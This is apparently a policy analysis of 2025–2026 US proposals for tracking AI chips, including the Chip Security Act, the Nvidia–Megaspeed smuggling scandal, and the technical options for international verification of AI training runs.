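Faisal reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, argued in December 2026 that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Security groups such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund also supported the bill.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the tracking mandates were potentially infeasible. That objection applies much more to the delay method than to audits, since BIS has inspected foreign buyers for years.

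In 2025 Nvidia publicly objected that built-in controls would undermine trust in its chips. It had to reassure Beijing as well as argue with Congress, because on 31 July China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip. Five days later Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips had no backdoors or kill switches and should never have them, because hackers could exploit a control built for one government.

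This objection applies much more to a remote kill switch than to a location check. But Nvidia had some reason for concern, since the May 2025 bill called for a study of ways to change how stolen chips work. Chinese customers might also avoid a chip they distrusted, even if the location check was harmless. By December 2026 this argument mattered less to Nvidia's sales. The company had told investors to expect no revenue from China, Faisal writes, although sales of less advanced chips there had still brought in $2.4 billion in the latest quarter.

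A group of companies signed a letter supporting the bill in June 2026. On 12 November, Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately called the measures feasible. By then, according to Newsroom America, the bill accepted inspections, company statements or location signals. This makes Foster's account less decisive, because a company could easily carry out inspections and still doubt that a worldwide signal system would work. Nvidia had also declined to elaborate on whether its own tracking software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

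On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that its "neocloud" customers outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits. A year earlier, Nvidia had planned to make the software optional. By the time of the announcement, it evidently thought it could impose some form of tracking on a large group of foreign customers. The announcement doesn't show how accurate the tracking is, and a smuggler could still buy through a company that isn't a neocloud. Nvidia could also drop the requirement later, which it couldn't do if the requirement were law.

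### From a committee vote to the defence bill

After the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, its sponsors turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Attaching a bill to it avoids separate votes in both chambers, but also lets the negotiators of the final text drop the bill quietly, as they did with the GAIN AI Act in 2025.

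A proposed House amendment of 28 June contained the Chip Security Act. On 14 July news outlets reported that three chip bills would go into the Senate's version of the NDAA, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The other two were:

- the AI Overwatch Act, which in its December form would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips;
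- the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment and give partner countries 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

A ban on Blackwell sales makes location checks more useful because it gives Chinese buyers a stronger reason to use smugglers. But combining the three bills gave opponents of the ban a reason to fight a package that included location checks, even if they didn't much mind the checks.

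The Chinese embassy condemned the plan. Its spokesperson, Liu Chang, said disrupting global supply chains served nobody's interest and told the United States to stop politicising trade and technology, Chow reports. The statement covered the whole package, but the supply-chain complaint applies much more clearly to the equipment and sales restrictions than to location checks.

Mills (2026) reported on 30 September, in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, that the two companies had lobbied the Trump administration to remove or soften the chip provisions. Mills names the AI Overwatch Act as one of the targets, so the report is better evidence of resistance to the sales ban than to location checks. Warren responded by asking Trump to confirm that Jensen Huang would not take part in the negotiations.

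By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the NDAA, but the Senate's version had passed only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The chip measures were in a proposed manager's amendment, a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill put together. The amendment would require security mechanisms that show whether chips had gone to countries of concern, according to Mollenkamp (2026, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*). This is close to the March committee text and looser than the original requirement to show each chip's location.

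### Nvidia, Megaspeed and the November scandal

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House version the same month. As introduced, the bill would have required export-controlled advanced chips to have a way to verify their location, starting within 180 days of enactment. Exporters would also have had to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security if they learned that chips had been diverted or tampered with.

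The affair mattered politically because Jensen Huang had argued for years against export controls and had access to President Trump, who took him to China in May 2026. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House select committee on China, wanted to know whether Chinese intelligence had influenced Huang's views and, through him, US policy. Mollenkamp reports that Senate Majority Leader John Thune supported an investigation but warned against making assumptions about how close Huang was to Trump.

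*'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month. Nvidia said it did so voluntarily. BIS had neither put Megaspeed on the Entity List nor sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, the formal notice that a company needs a licence to supply a particular customer. If this account is right, the government had strong enough suspicions to ask for records but had not used its ordinary power to restrict the sales.

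The Chip Security Act would have addressed only part of this problem. If Megaspeed had moved chips to China, a signal check or a surprise inspection might have revealed it. If it kept the chips in its own data centres and rented them to Chinese companies, as the main public accounts describe, every chip would have passed a location check. BIS's rule of 16 November addressed remote use more directly. Moolenaar called the rule "an important step" in Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The scandal gave the bill's supporters a reason to act quickly, but it supported the case for cloud customer checks more than the case for location checks.

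The administration tried to limit the response. PBS News reports that on 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that no further limits were needed on sales of older Nvidia chips to China, because the restrictions were adequate and BIS had curtailed remote access. A week later Trump called the reinstated Huang "absolutely fine", according to *Trump doubles down on support for Nvidia CEO amid national security concerns* (Sinkewicz, 2026). On 29 November, *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reported that federal investigators were examining whether companies had unlawfully rerouted chips, and that Commerce had restricted seven Asian firms.

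### Huang's testimony and Scott's endorsement

Two House committees questioned Huang behind closed doors for 11 hours on 1 December. In his prepared statement, he said he believed that Nvidia had obeyed the law and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. He also said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China, but Meeks did not say that Huang had linked those chips to Megaspeed.

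The committee's Republicans reported that Huang could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on Megaspeed or why it had stopped selling to the company. His answers don't show that Nvidia lacked records. But the Chip Security Act would allow the government to keep its own record of chips and their users. With such a record, the committees could have learned at least how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed without asking Huang.

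Meeks also asked why the administration hadn't warned Nvidia or adopted new rules against smuggling. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, ordered Commerce to preserve its records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and Super Micro and asked for a list of every "is informed" letter since January 2025. These questions also apply to any location check, because an alarm helps only if BIS acts on it.

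Scott's approval was the last the chip bills needed to be added to the NDAA. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, but the Banking Committee handles export controls in the Senate. Scott signed off on 3 December, shortly before opening a televised hearing with Huang. He told the hearing that members of both parties were "of one mind" on national security, and asked whether American companies could handle sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott described the hearing as fact-finding, while Warren accused Huang of repeatedly lying to justify his sales to China.

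Huang planned to tell the senators that Nvidia had not knowingly sold advanced chips to companies that diverted them, and promised to "get to the bottom of" the matter, according to CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that when Scott questioned him, Huang publicly conceded: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". The admission removed one possible argument against the bill, that diversion was too uncertain to justify new rules. Huang didn't say how many chips were smuggled, so his admission doesn't help decide between CNAS's low and high estimates.

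### What could still stop the bill

Leaders had not published the final NDAA text by 4 December but expected to within days, so the deadline and the list of accepted checks could still change. In Faisal's summary of the agreement, Commerce would require "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that negotiators kept the weaker alternatives.

The White House had not clearly taken a position on location checks. On 1 December Trump played down calls for tighter controls on Blackwell chips and suggested he might accept selling them to China once newer chips made them obsolete, according to *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang* (Stanciuc, 2026). His stance conflicts with the 18-month ban in the AI Overwatch Act but not necessarily with the Chip Security Act, since a president could want more chip sales and still want to know where the chips go.

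Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought Trump would have to sign the package because he wanted more defence spending and money for the war with Iran. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, estimated up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass. Both spoke to Marketplace for *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), published the day Scott endorsed the bills. West's argument is good but not conclusive, because Trump vetoed the NDAA in December 2020 and Congress overrode him.

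Congress also had little time to pass the bill. Control of Congress changes in January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses. If Trump signed the NDAA in December 2026 with the one-year deadline intact, Commerce could wait until December 2027 to require the checks.

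## 2023 to 2026: international monitoring of training runs

A treaty limiting AI training would require governments to check one another's compliance, whereas a chip location check helps one government enforce its own export rules. Calls for an international body to do the checking began in 2023. No government appears to have publicly proposed or tested inspections of another country's training runs.

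### The agency people asked for and the bodies governments created

In May 2023 OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most powerful AI projects. Any project above a threshold of capability or compute would come under an authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. They thought tracking compute and energy use might make this practical. The following month UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but noted that only member states could create one.

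Governments held summits and set up panels and testing institutes instead of monitoring training runs internationally. In November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The declaration set no limits on training. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models. Several governments then formed a network of AI safety institutes, without China. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

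None of these bodies can inspect a data centre, require a country to report its training runs, or penalise a country that breaks a promise. Since 2025, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has collected voluntary reports from AI companies on how they manage risk. A UN advisory body considered a stronger institution in its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, and left it as an option in case the risks became more serious.

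Belfield proposed building an agency in steps. The safety institutes would start by testing models, then agree on common safeguards, monitor compliance, and finally try out audits and inspections of data centres. Like the IAEA, the agency would also help its members benefit from the technology. The institutes have done some joint testing, but no trial inspections have followed.

### What rival states would have to prove

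If two rival states agree not to train models above a certain size, each has to convince the other that it is keeping to the limit. The best evidence is the training code, the data and the weights, which are also what each state most wants to protect. Scher and Thiergart think that in some futures this information could be as sensitive as the locations of nuclear weapons.

Neither the United States nor China can rely on the other's chips to verify training runs. A US regulator can trust a signature from an Nvidia chip as long as nobody has extracted the chip's signing key. A Chinese inspector would also have to worry that Nvidia or the US government had built in a way to forge the signature, and an American inspector would have the same worry about Chinese chips.

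Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four claims that an inspector has to check:

- The declared training runs and other work happened as described.
- That work obeyed the rules.
- The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- There are no hidden data centres, and no large collections of chips scattered over many sites.

A state that wants to cheat needs to get past only one of these checks. If an inspector has a 90% chance of catching a breach of any of the first three but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, a rational state that wants to cheat will build a hidden data centre.

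Baker and colleagues consider only work that takes thousands of high-end chips several months. To protect secrets, they propose a small trusted cluster, as Shavit did, and describe how two hostile states might share it. The inspecting state would supply and operate the computers. The inspected state would guard the room, search people as they leave and block radio signals, so that little more than "pass" or "fail" gets out.

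### Chips and cables

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check all four claims on its own. One layer uses the AI chips themselves, two use separate devices, and three rely on people.

Security features in the chips would give the most detailed evidence, because they could record exactly which code and data a chip used, but they are also the hardest to trust. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. If no update could fix a flaw, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

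A network tap avoids some of this because it is a separate device and requires no changes to the AI chip. It copies a random sample of the data passing between servers or chips. Training produces far more traffic between groups of chips than inference does, so if an operator declares only inference but the taps record large exchanges across the whole cluster, the declaration is probably false.

Taps miss work that never crosses a tapped cable, and they can't read encrypted traffic unless the operator shares the key. The strongest version would tap every link between chips. Manufacturers keep the design of the linking equipment secret and sometimes package it with the chip, so they would have to redesign or modify it. Taps further from the chips could fit existing data centres but would capture less. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* puts the tap furthest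 from the chips, on the data centre's link to the outside world. This needs far fewer devices but would not help find undeclared compute.

The inspected state would reasonably fear that a network tap could spy on it or sabotage its data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use one simple, open-source design, watch the devices being made, take random samples apart, and keep the taps off the internet. Taps are still some way from being ready for a treaty, because even if both sides trusted them, researchers would still have to work out how to show from the recorded traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job.

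### Power meters and other physical sensors

Sensors can measure a chip's power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals without reading its data. An inspector uses the readings to estimate how much work the chips did, then subtracts the work the operator declared. A large remainder suggests an undeclared job. A declared job that ran unusually slowly also suggests one, because the chips may have been doing other work at the same time.

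The subtraction is difficult because developers often repeat calculations during training to save memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a developer declares a run of 10^25 FLOP, but the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. A third of the chips' work would then look unexplained, although nobody had cheated. A dishonest developer could also hide a second job by claiming repeated calculations that never happened. The inspector would have to re-run part of the declared job on the trusted cluster to find out, so the sensors are of limited use without that cluster.

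Measurement errors also leave room to cheat. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100s and the inspector can account for their work to within 5%, a margin equivalent to 5,000 chips. At 40% of full speed, that many chips could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 58 days, but a run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than a year and a half. Sensors are therefore much better at enforcing a high limit on training compute than a low one.

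Scher and Thiergart suggest a way to make power readings harder to fake. An inspector would briefly review the code while the chips did their usual approved work, and record the pattern of power use as a baseline from the actual machines. Afterwards the inspector would look only at the power readings, and ask to see the code again if the pattern changed. But this exposes the code for a short time, and the inspector has to be sure that the chips are really running the code under review.

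The sensors could be fairly simple, and owners could add them to existing data centres. A precise system might need one for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions. One per server rack would be cheaper but would increase the margin of error.

### People who might talk

A large training run needs many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence all depend on it being hard to keep that many people quiet.

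In a whistleblower programme, employees could see some of what their employer had told the inspectors and report anything false. Baker and colleagues propose financial rewards for reports and regular meetings in person, because a government can monitor phones and email. Scher and Thiergart add guarantees of asylum. If 287 people knew of a violation and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. If only 20 knew, it would be 18%. The real chance would also depend on how carefully the state chose and watched those people, and a state hiding a forbidden project would presumably be very careful.

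Interviews can catch people who don't intend to reveal anything. Inspectors would ask many employees the same narrow, agreed questions and look for contradictions. Reliable lie detectors would make the interviews much more effective, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

Intelligence agencies can monitor a state without its permission, through spies, hacking and intercepted messages. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than from its own inspectors. But an agency may be unable to show other countries its evidence without exposing its source, and they may not believe its claims without seeing the evidence.

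States could use all of these human sources at short notice, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal team. As AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people may need to know. These sources could still protect the technical measures, because a state would need engineers to tamper with chips or sensors, and any of them might talk.

### Satellites and electricity

Large data centres are visible from above, mainly because of their cooling equipment. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites reliably detect sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Infrared images can help, since a working data centre stays at about the same temperature day and night. But satellites can't easily tell an AI data centre from an ordinary one, and they can't always tell a data centre from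 another industrial building.

Electricity records are a second clue. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW, which is difficult to draw from a public grid unnoticed. But a state could generate the power itself, for example with reactors like those on some aircraft carriers, which produce up to a few hundred megawatts.

The research group Epoch AI used public information (permits, company documents and satellite images) to locate data centres that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It traced 15.7 million of the chips to a company but not always to a building. It looked only for large sites, and governments with spies and better satellites could find more.

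All of these methods are available now. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to the six layers, because a state could hide a data centre underground, under water or inside another kind of building. Hiding it would cost more and involve more people, which would give whistleblowers and spies a better chance of exposing it.

### How long the work would take

Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 how long states would need to design and introduce each measure. No state appears to have started a programme to do so, so the last column shows when the measures would be ready if work began in December 2026.

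| Measure | Estimate | Ready by the end of |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips at declared sites | Under 1 year | 2027 |
| Satellite searches, interviews and whistleblower programmes | Under 1 year | 2027 |
| Joint monitoring of what enters and leaves data centres | Under 2 years | 2028 |
| Sensors for power use and network traffic | 1 to 3 years | 2027 to 2029 |
| Partial re-running of declared work | 1 to 5 years | 2027 to 2031 |
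| A data centre that both sides trust | 1 to 6 years | 2027 to 2032 |
| FlexHEG devices | 2 to 5 years | 2028 to 2031 |

Scher and Thiergart had low confidence in most of these rough estimates and called their assumptions very optimistic, since they assumed strong political will around the world. But the split between quick and slow measures seems sound, because the quick ones use people and existing equipment, while the slow ones need hardware that two hostile states both trust. Ansari likewise found that the mechanisms that treaties need most are the least mature.

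Counting chips can't replace checking what they are doing. An inspector could confirm within a year that a site has 50,000 chips without knowing whether they had trained a forbidden model. Baker and colleagues found that most of the technical problems they listed were getting little or no research in early 2025. They mention grants of $4.1 million for FlexHEG research in 2024, about the price of 140 H100s.

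The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on in-person inspections and shutdowns instead of the missing technology. If inspectors couldn't establish that chips were doing only permitted work, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. This would probably work at declared sites, but it would also stop medical research, business software and anything else running on those chips. Few governments would accept that unless they were very frightened of AI.

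### One undeclared data centre

Suppose States A and B agree that neither will train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Both declare their data centres and admit inspectors, but State B leaves out one site, which holds 20,000 H100s bought before the agreement. Running at 40% of full speed, those chips could reach the limit in about 145 days.

The taps, sensors and chip inspections at B's declared sites would find nothing wrong, because all the forbidden work is elsewhere. Random inspections could have revealed that chips were missing if B had declared the 20,000 chips and then moved them, but B never declared them. State A could compare sales records with B's declaration, but those records are incomplete. Not counting chips in China, Epoch AI could not attribute about 3.4 million chips to a major owner, which is 168 times as many as B needs.

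The site would use about 26 MW, so A's satellites should detect it, but B could describe it as an ordinary data centre for banking or video. B could also split the chips among four sites of 6.5 MW each, below the size that satellites reliably detect, and train the model over slower connections.

That leaves people and intelligence. Say A has a 30% chance of identifying the site from satellite images and electricity records, a 30% chance of hearing from a whistleblower, and a 40% chance of learning about it from spies. If these chances were independent, A would have a 71% chance of finding out:

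1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.706

The figures are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. The three chances are also unlikely to be independent, since a small, carefully chosen team in an unremarkable building would lower all of them.

If A becomes suspicious, it can ask to inspect the undeclared site. Six of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared provide for such "challenge inspections", although two of the eight include no method of finding a hidden site. If B refuses or delays, Baker and colleagues suggest that A increase the pressure gradually, first requesting an explanation, then demanding that B pause some of its chips, and then imposing partial penalties. A refusal to cooperate could itself count as a breach.

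State A has less than five months to do all this. Once training ends, State B can copy the weights elsewhere, and finding the chips after that does not recover the model.

A lower limit makes A's task much harder. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, B would need only 2,000 H100s for the same 145 days. They would draw 2.6 MW, far too little for satellites to detect reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detecting hidden sites is the first part of a treaty to fail as the limit falls, while tracking new chips and watching declared sites remain feasible for longer.

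### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The IAEA is a useful model for the routine work. States declare their nuclear material, and inspectors count it, take samples and install cameras and seals. They also check a plant's design during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms or pipes. All of this could carry over to data centres. The IAEA generally reports violators to the UN Security Council rather than punishing them itself, and an AI agency would need a similar arrangement.

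Both supply chains also rely on a limited number of manufacturers. Belfield notes that each of the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. In this respect, chips should be easier to control than nuclear equipment.

The IAEA's history also shows the danger of inspecting only what a state declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret programme to enrich uranium while the agency was checking the material Iraq had declared. The agency's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. A treaty on AI training would need such access from the start.

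The comparison with nuclear inspections fails because inspectors can't tell from a chip itself how it has been used. An instrument can show how far uranium has been enriched, but an H100 looks the same whether it has trained a forbidden model or forecast the weather. Inspectors have to find out what the chip computed, which requires access to the owner's confidential information.

The compute needed for a given AI capability also keeps falling as algorithms improve, whereas the IAEA has long used 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as the amount that might be enough for a bomb. If the compute requirement halved every year, the number of chips needed in the example above would fall from 20,000 to 625 after five years, and the site would need less than 1 MW. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that verification could permanently stop a dangerous capability from spreading,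 but they think it could give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences.

### Calls to slow down in 2026

Political interest grew in 2026, much of it from inside AI companies. On 28 July, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This comes close to asking for the research that Baker and colleagues found missing.

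In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would require leading developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

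Evaluators inside a company would be the closest thing yet to resident inspectors, but a government can require them of its own companies without a treaty. The waiting period would be especially hard to check in another country, because an inspector would have to know when the stronger model was finished and what its developer was using it for. Power readings might show that a model was running, but not whether it was answering customers or designing its successor.

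Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal on 30 November, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower figures being better. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

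Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on ability doesn't become outdated when algorithms improve. A trusted cluster could also calculate perplexity without revealing the model. But a state could hand over a weaker model and hide its best one, so inspectors would still need to know what the chips had trained.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan offered to collaborate but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also argued that using it would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text. These are strong objections to using perplexity alone, but they don't count against limits on ability in general.

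David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected to Amodei's legislation on political grounds, calling it "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The charge is plausible for costly requirements that small competitors can't meet, but less so for rules that apply only to the few companies able to train the most powerful models.

Supporters of pacing also didn't necessarily support every kind of check. In September the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include OpenAI, Google and Nvidia according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), urged Congress to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defence bill. The council argued that even the impression of growing US government control over American technology would be harmful. A treaty on training runs would involve far more government control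 than a location check, though OpenAI's membership doesn't prove that it agreed with the letter.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. They also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

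Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government explained how this would work. The announced terms of the two meetings included no limit on training, no exchange of compute figures and no inspections.

An incident channel could still be a first step toward a limit on training. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before their first agreement to limit long-range missiles. Each side checked that agreement mainly with its own satellites, because missile silos are visible from space. The United States and China could not check a limit on training by satellite, so they would need intrusive inspections much earlier in the process.

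### The nearest thing to a government test

Governments have tried some parts of what an inspection would need. BIS surveyed American developers about their training runs in 2024 but had no independent way to check the answers. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission request documents and evaluate models, but this doesn't by itself establish how much compute a developer used.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has come closest to testing the technology itself. Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which the institute worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. They ran safety tests on hardware whose security features kept both the model and the test questions secret. Two rival states would need something similar to test each other's models. But in the pilot the company cooperated and the model was already trained,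 and the pilot did not try to check how the company had trained it or whether the company had another model elsewhere.

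## What blocked each proposal

None of the six main proposals was law by 6 December 2026, though congressional leaders had agreed to put location checks in the defence bill. No government had publicly proposed monitoring another country's training runs. Resistance and demand can't be measured directly, so the ratings below are based on votes, formal objections and public statements.

| Proposal | Furthest stage reached | Industry resistance | Technical readiness | Main design flaw | Political demand |
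|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage limits built into chips | Study clause in the original Chip Security Act, narrowed in a later draft | Strong: Nvidia publicly rejects kill switches | Low: no working prototype | Whoever renews the licences can shut down data centres abroad | Weak: governments paid for studies |
| Location verification | Leaders agreed in December 2026 to attach it to the defence bill | Strong until autumn 2026, then weaker | High for audits, moderate for signal delay | Owners can prepare for scheduled audits, and rented-out chips pass every check | Strong, especially after November 2026 |
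| Chip registries | Optional clause in the Chip Security Act | Little on record | High | They miss chips already sold and rely on resellers' reports | Weak |
| Cloud customer checks (KYC) | Proposed rule, January 2024 | Mixed: commenters in 2021 generally supported identity checks | High within one company, lower across several | Customers can split a job or use a foreign cloud company | Weak for identifying customers, strong for excluding Chinese ones |
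| Training reports | Proposed rule, September 2024, after one mandatory survey | Little on record | High | Nobody can independently check the answers | Collapsed in January 2025 |
| International monitoring | Draft treaties by researchers | Untested, since no government has proposed it | High for counting chips, low for checking what they compute | A state can hide a data centre | Very weak among governments |

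### Did a proposal move when only demand changed?

The Nvidia scandal changed the politics of location verification between 12 November and 3 December 2026, while the engineering hardly changed. Tim Scott then gave the approval the bill still needed. The timing is weaker evidence of the scandal's effect than it looks, because Congress finishes the defence bill every December and Scott had to take a position around then anyway. A House committee had also approved the location verification bill unanimously in March. The scandal probably removed the last obstacle to a bill that already had a lot of support.

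The proposal for training reports stalled when a new president revoked the order behind it, although developers could still count the operations used in training just as accurately as before.

This explanation fits customer checks less well. The House voted overwhelmingly in January 2026 to let BIS control remote access to chips, so plenty of demand existed for stopping Chinese companies from renting them. BIS still didn't finish the identity rule, even though President Trump's 2021 order had called for it. BIS restricted certain data centres instead.

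Strong concern about smuggling also did little to advance usage limits, and instead built support for the measure that was easier to carry out. A chip that stops working when its licence expires would hurt a smuggler much more than an audit would, if the lock worked. But the technology wasn't ready, and foreign buyers had good reason to fear it.

International monitoring hasn't really faced this test. The AI company employees and chief executives who called for a slower pace in 2026 can't sign a treaty. Mills reports that President Trump rejected international regulation and joint safety arrangements with China, saying the United States would not "put on brakes for AI". He agreed with Xi on a channel for AI incidents, but that is a much smaller step than admitting inspectors.

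### Did concessions win over the opponents?

By July 2025 the revised Chip Security Act allowed audits as an alternative to signals from the chip and stated that nothing in it directed the Commerce Secretary to require kill switches. Those changes met two of the industry's main objections, but the Semiconductor Industry Association still opposed the bill eight months later, and another trade group opposed it in September 2026. According to Mills, Nvidia and AMD wanted to remove or soften provisions that month, including proposed changes to the Chip Security Act.

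Some companies did come to support the bill, and a group of them signed a letter saying so in June 2026, after the redrafting and before the scandal. Nvidia reportedly changed its position much later, when the bill looked likely to pass, so the concessions probably had less influence on its decision.

The concessions may have mattered more to legislators than to lobbyists, but this is hard to show because no committee seems to have voted on the stricter 2025 text. The March 2026 committee vote was 42 to 0, so a stricter bill could have lost 20 of those votes and still passed. Negotiators of the defence bill might have been less willing to accept it.

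BIS didn't finish the rule on cloud customer checks, even after accepting several of the companies' requests, including the one to leave out foreign subsidiaries.

### Did the easy proposals do better?

Technical difficulty only partly explains which proposals stalled. The two hardest, usage limits and international monitoring, made the least progress. But training reports, customer checks and registries were the easiest to build, and all three stalled. Location verification got further than those three, although it was harder to build in its original form.

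Ansari rates the monitoring of cloud billing records as "currently deployable" because providers already collect the data. In one set of tests, software used signals such as power use and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Even so, providers had a reasonable way to start identifying which of their large customers were training models. Ansari also thinks the 2023 executive order showed that governments can administer reporting based on compute, although nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if companies tried to cheat.

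The Chip Security Act complicates this comparison. Its drafters made it easier to carry out by accepting audits, so the version that reached the defence bill negotiations was about as easy to carry out as a registry. It differed from a registry in that many legislators wanted it.

### Lobbying money and contacts

Nvidia reported spending $4.97 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* by the Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence. That was about seven times the company's 2024 spending, but far below Meta's $26.29 million or Amazon's $17.89 million. Three trade groups that Nvidia belongs to also lobbied in 2025: the Information Technology Industry Council spent $2.88 million, TechNet $1.97 million and the Semiconductor Industry Association $1.82 million.

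The lobbying totals that NVIDIA and SEMI, a trade group, reported cover every subject they lobbied on. NVIDIA reported $1.29 million for the first quarter of 2026 across five areas, including energy and workforce policy (NVIDIA, 2026). It didn't divide the money among bills or state which side it took. SEMI reported $470,000 for the second quarter and listed the Chip Security Act as one of 11 bills in the trade category alone (SEMI, 2026).

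Senator Jim Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million against his earlier bill, but that figure appears to be the company's entire lobbying budget for 2025.

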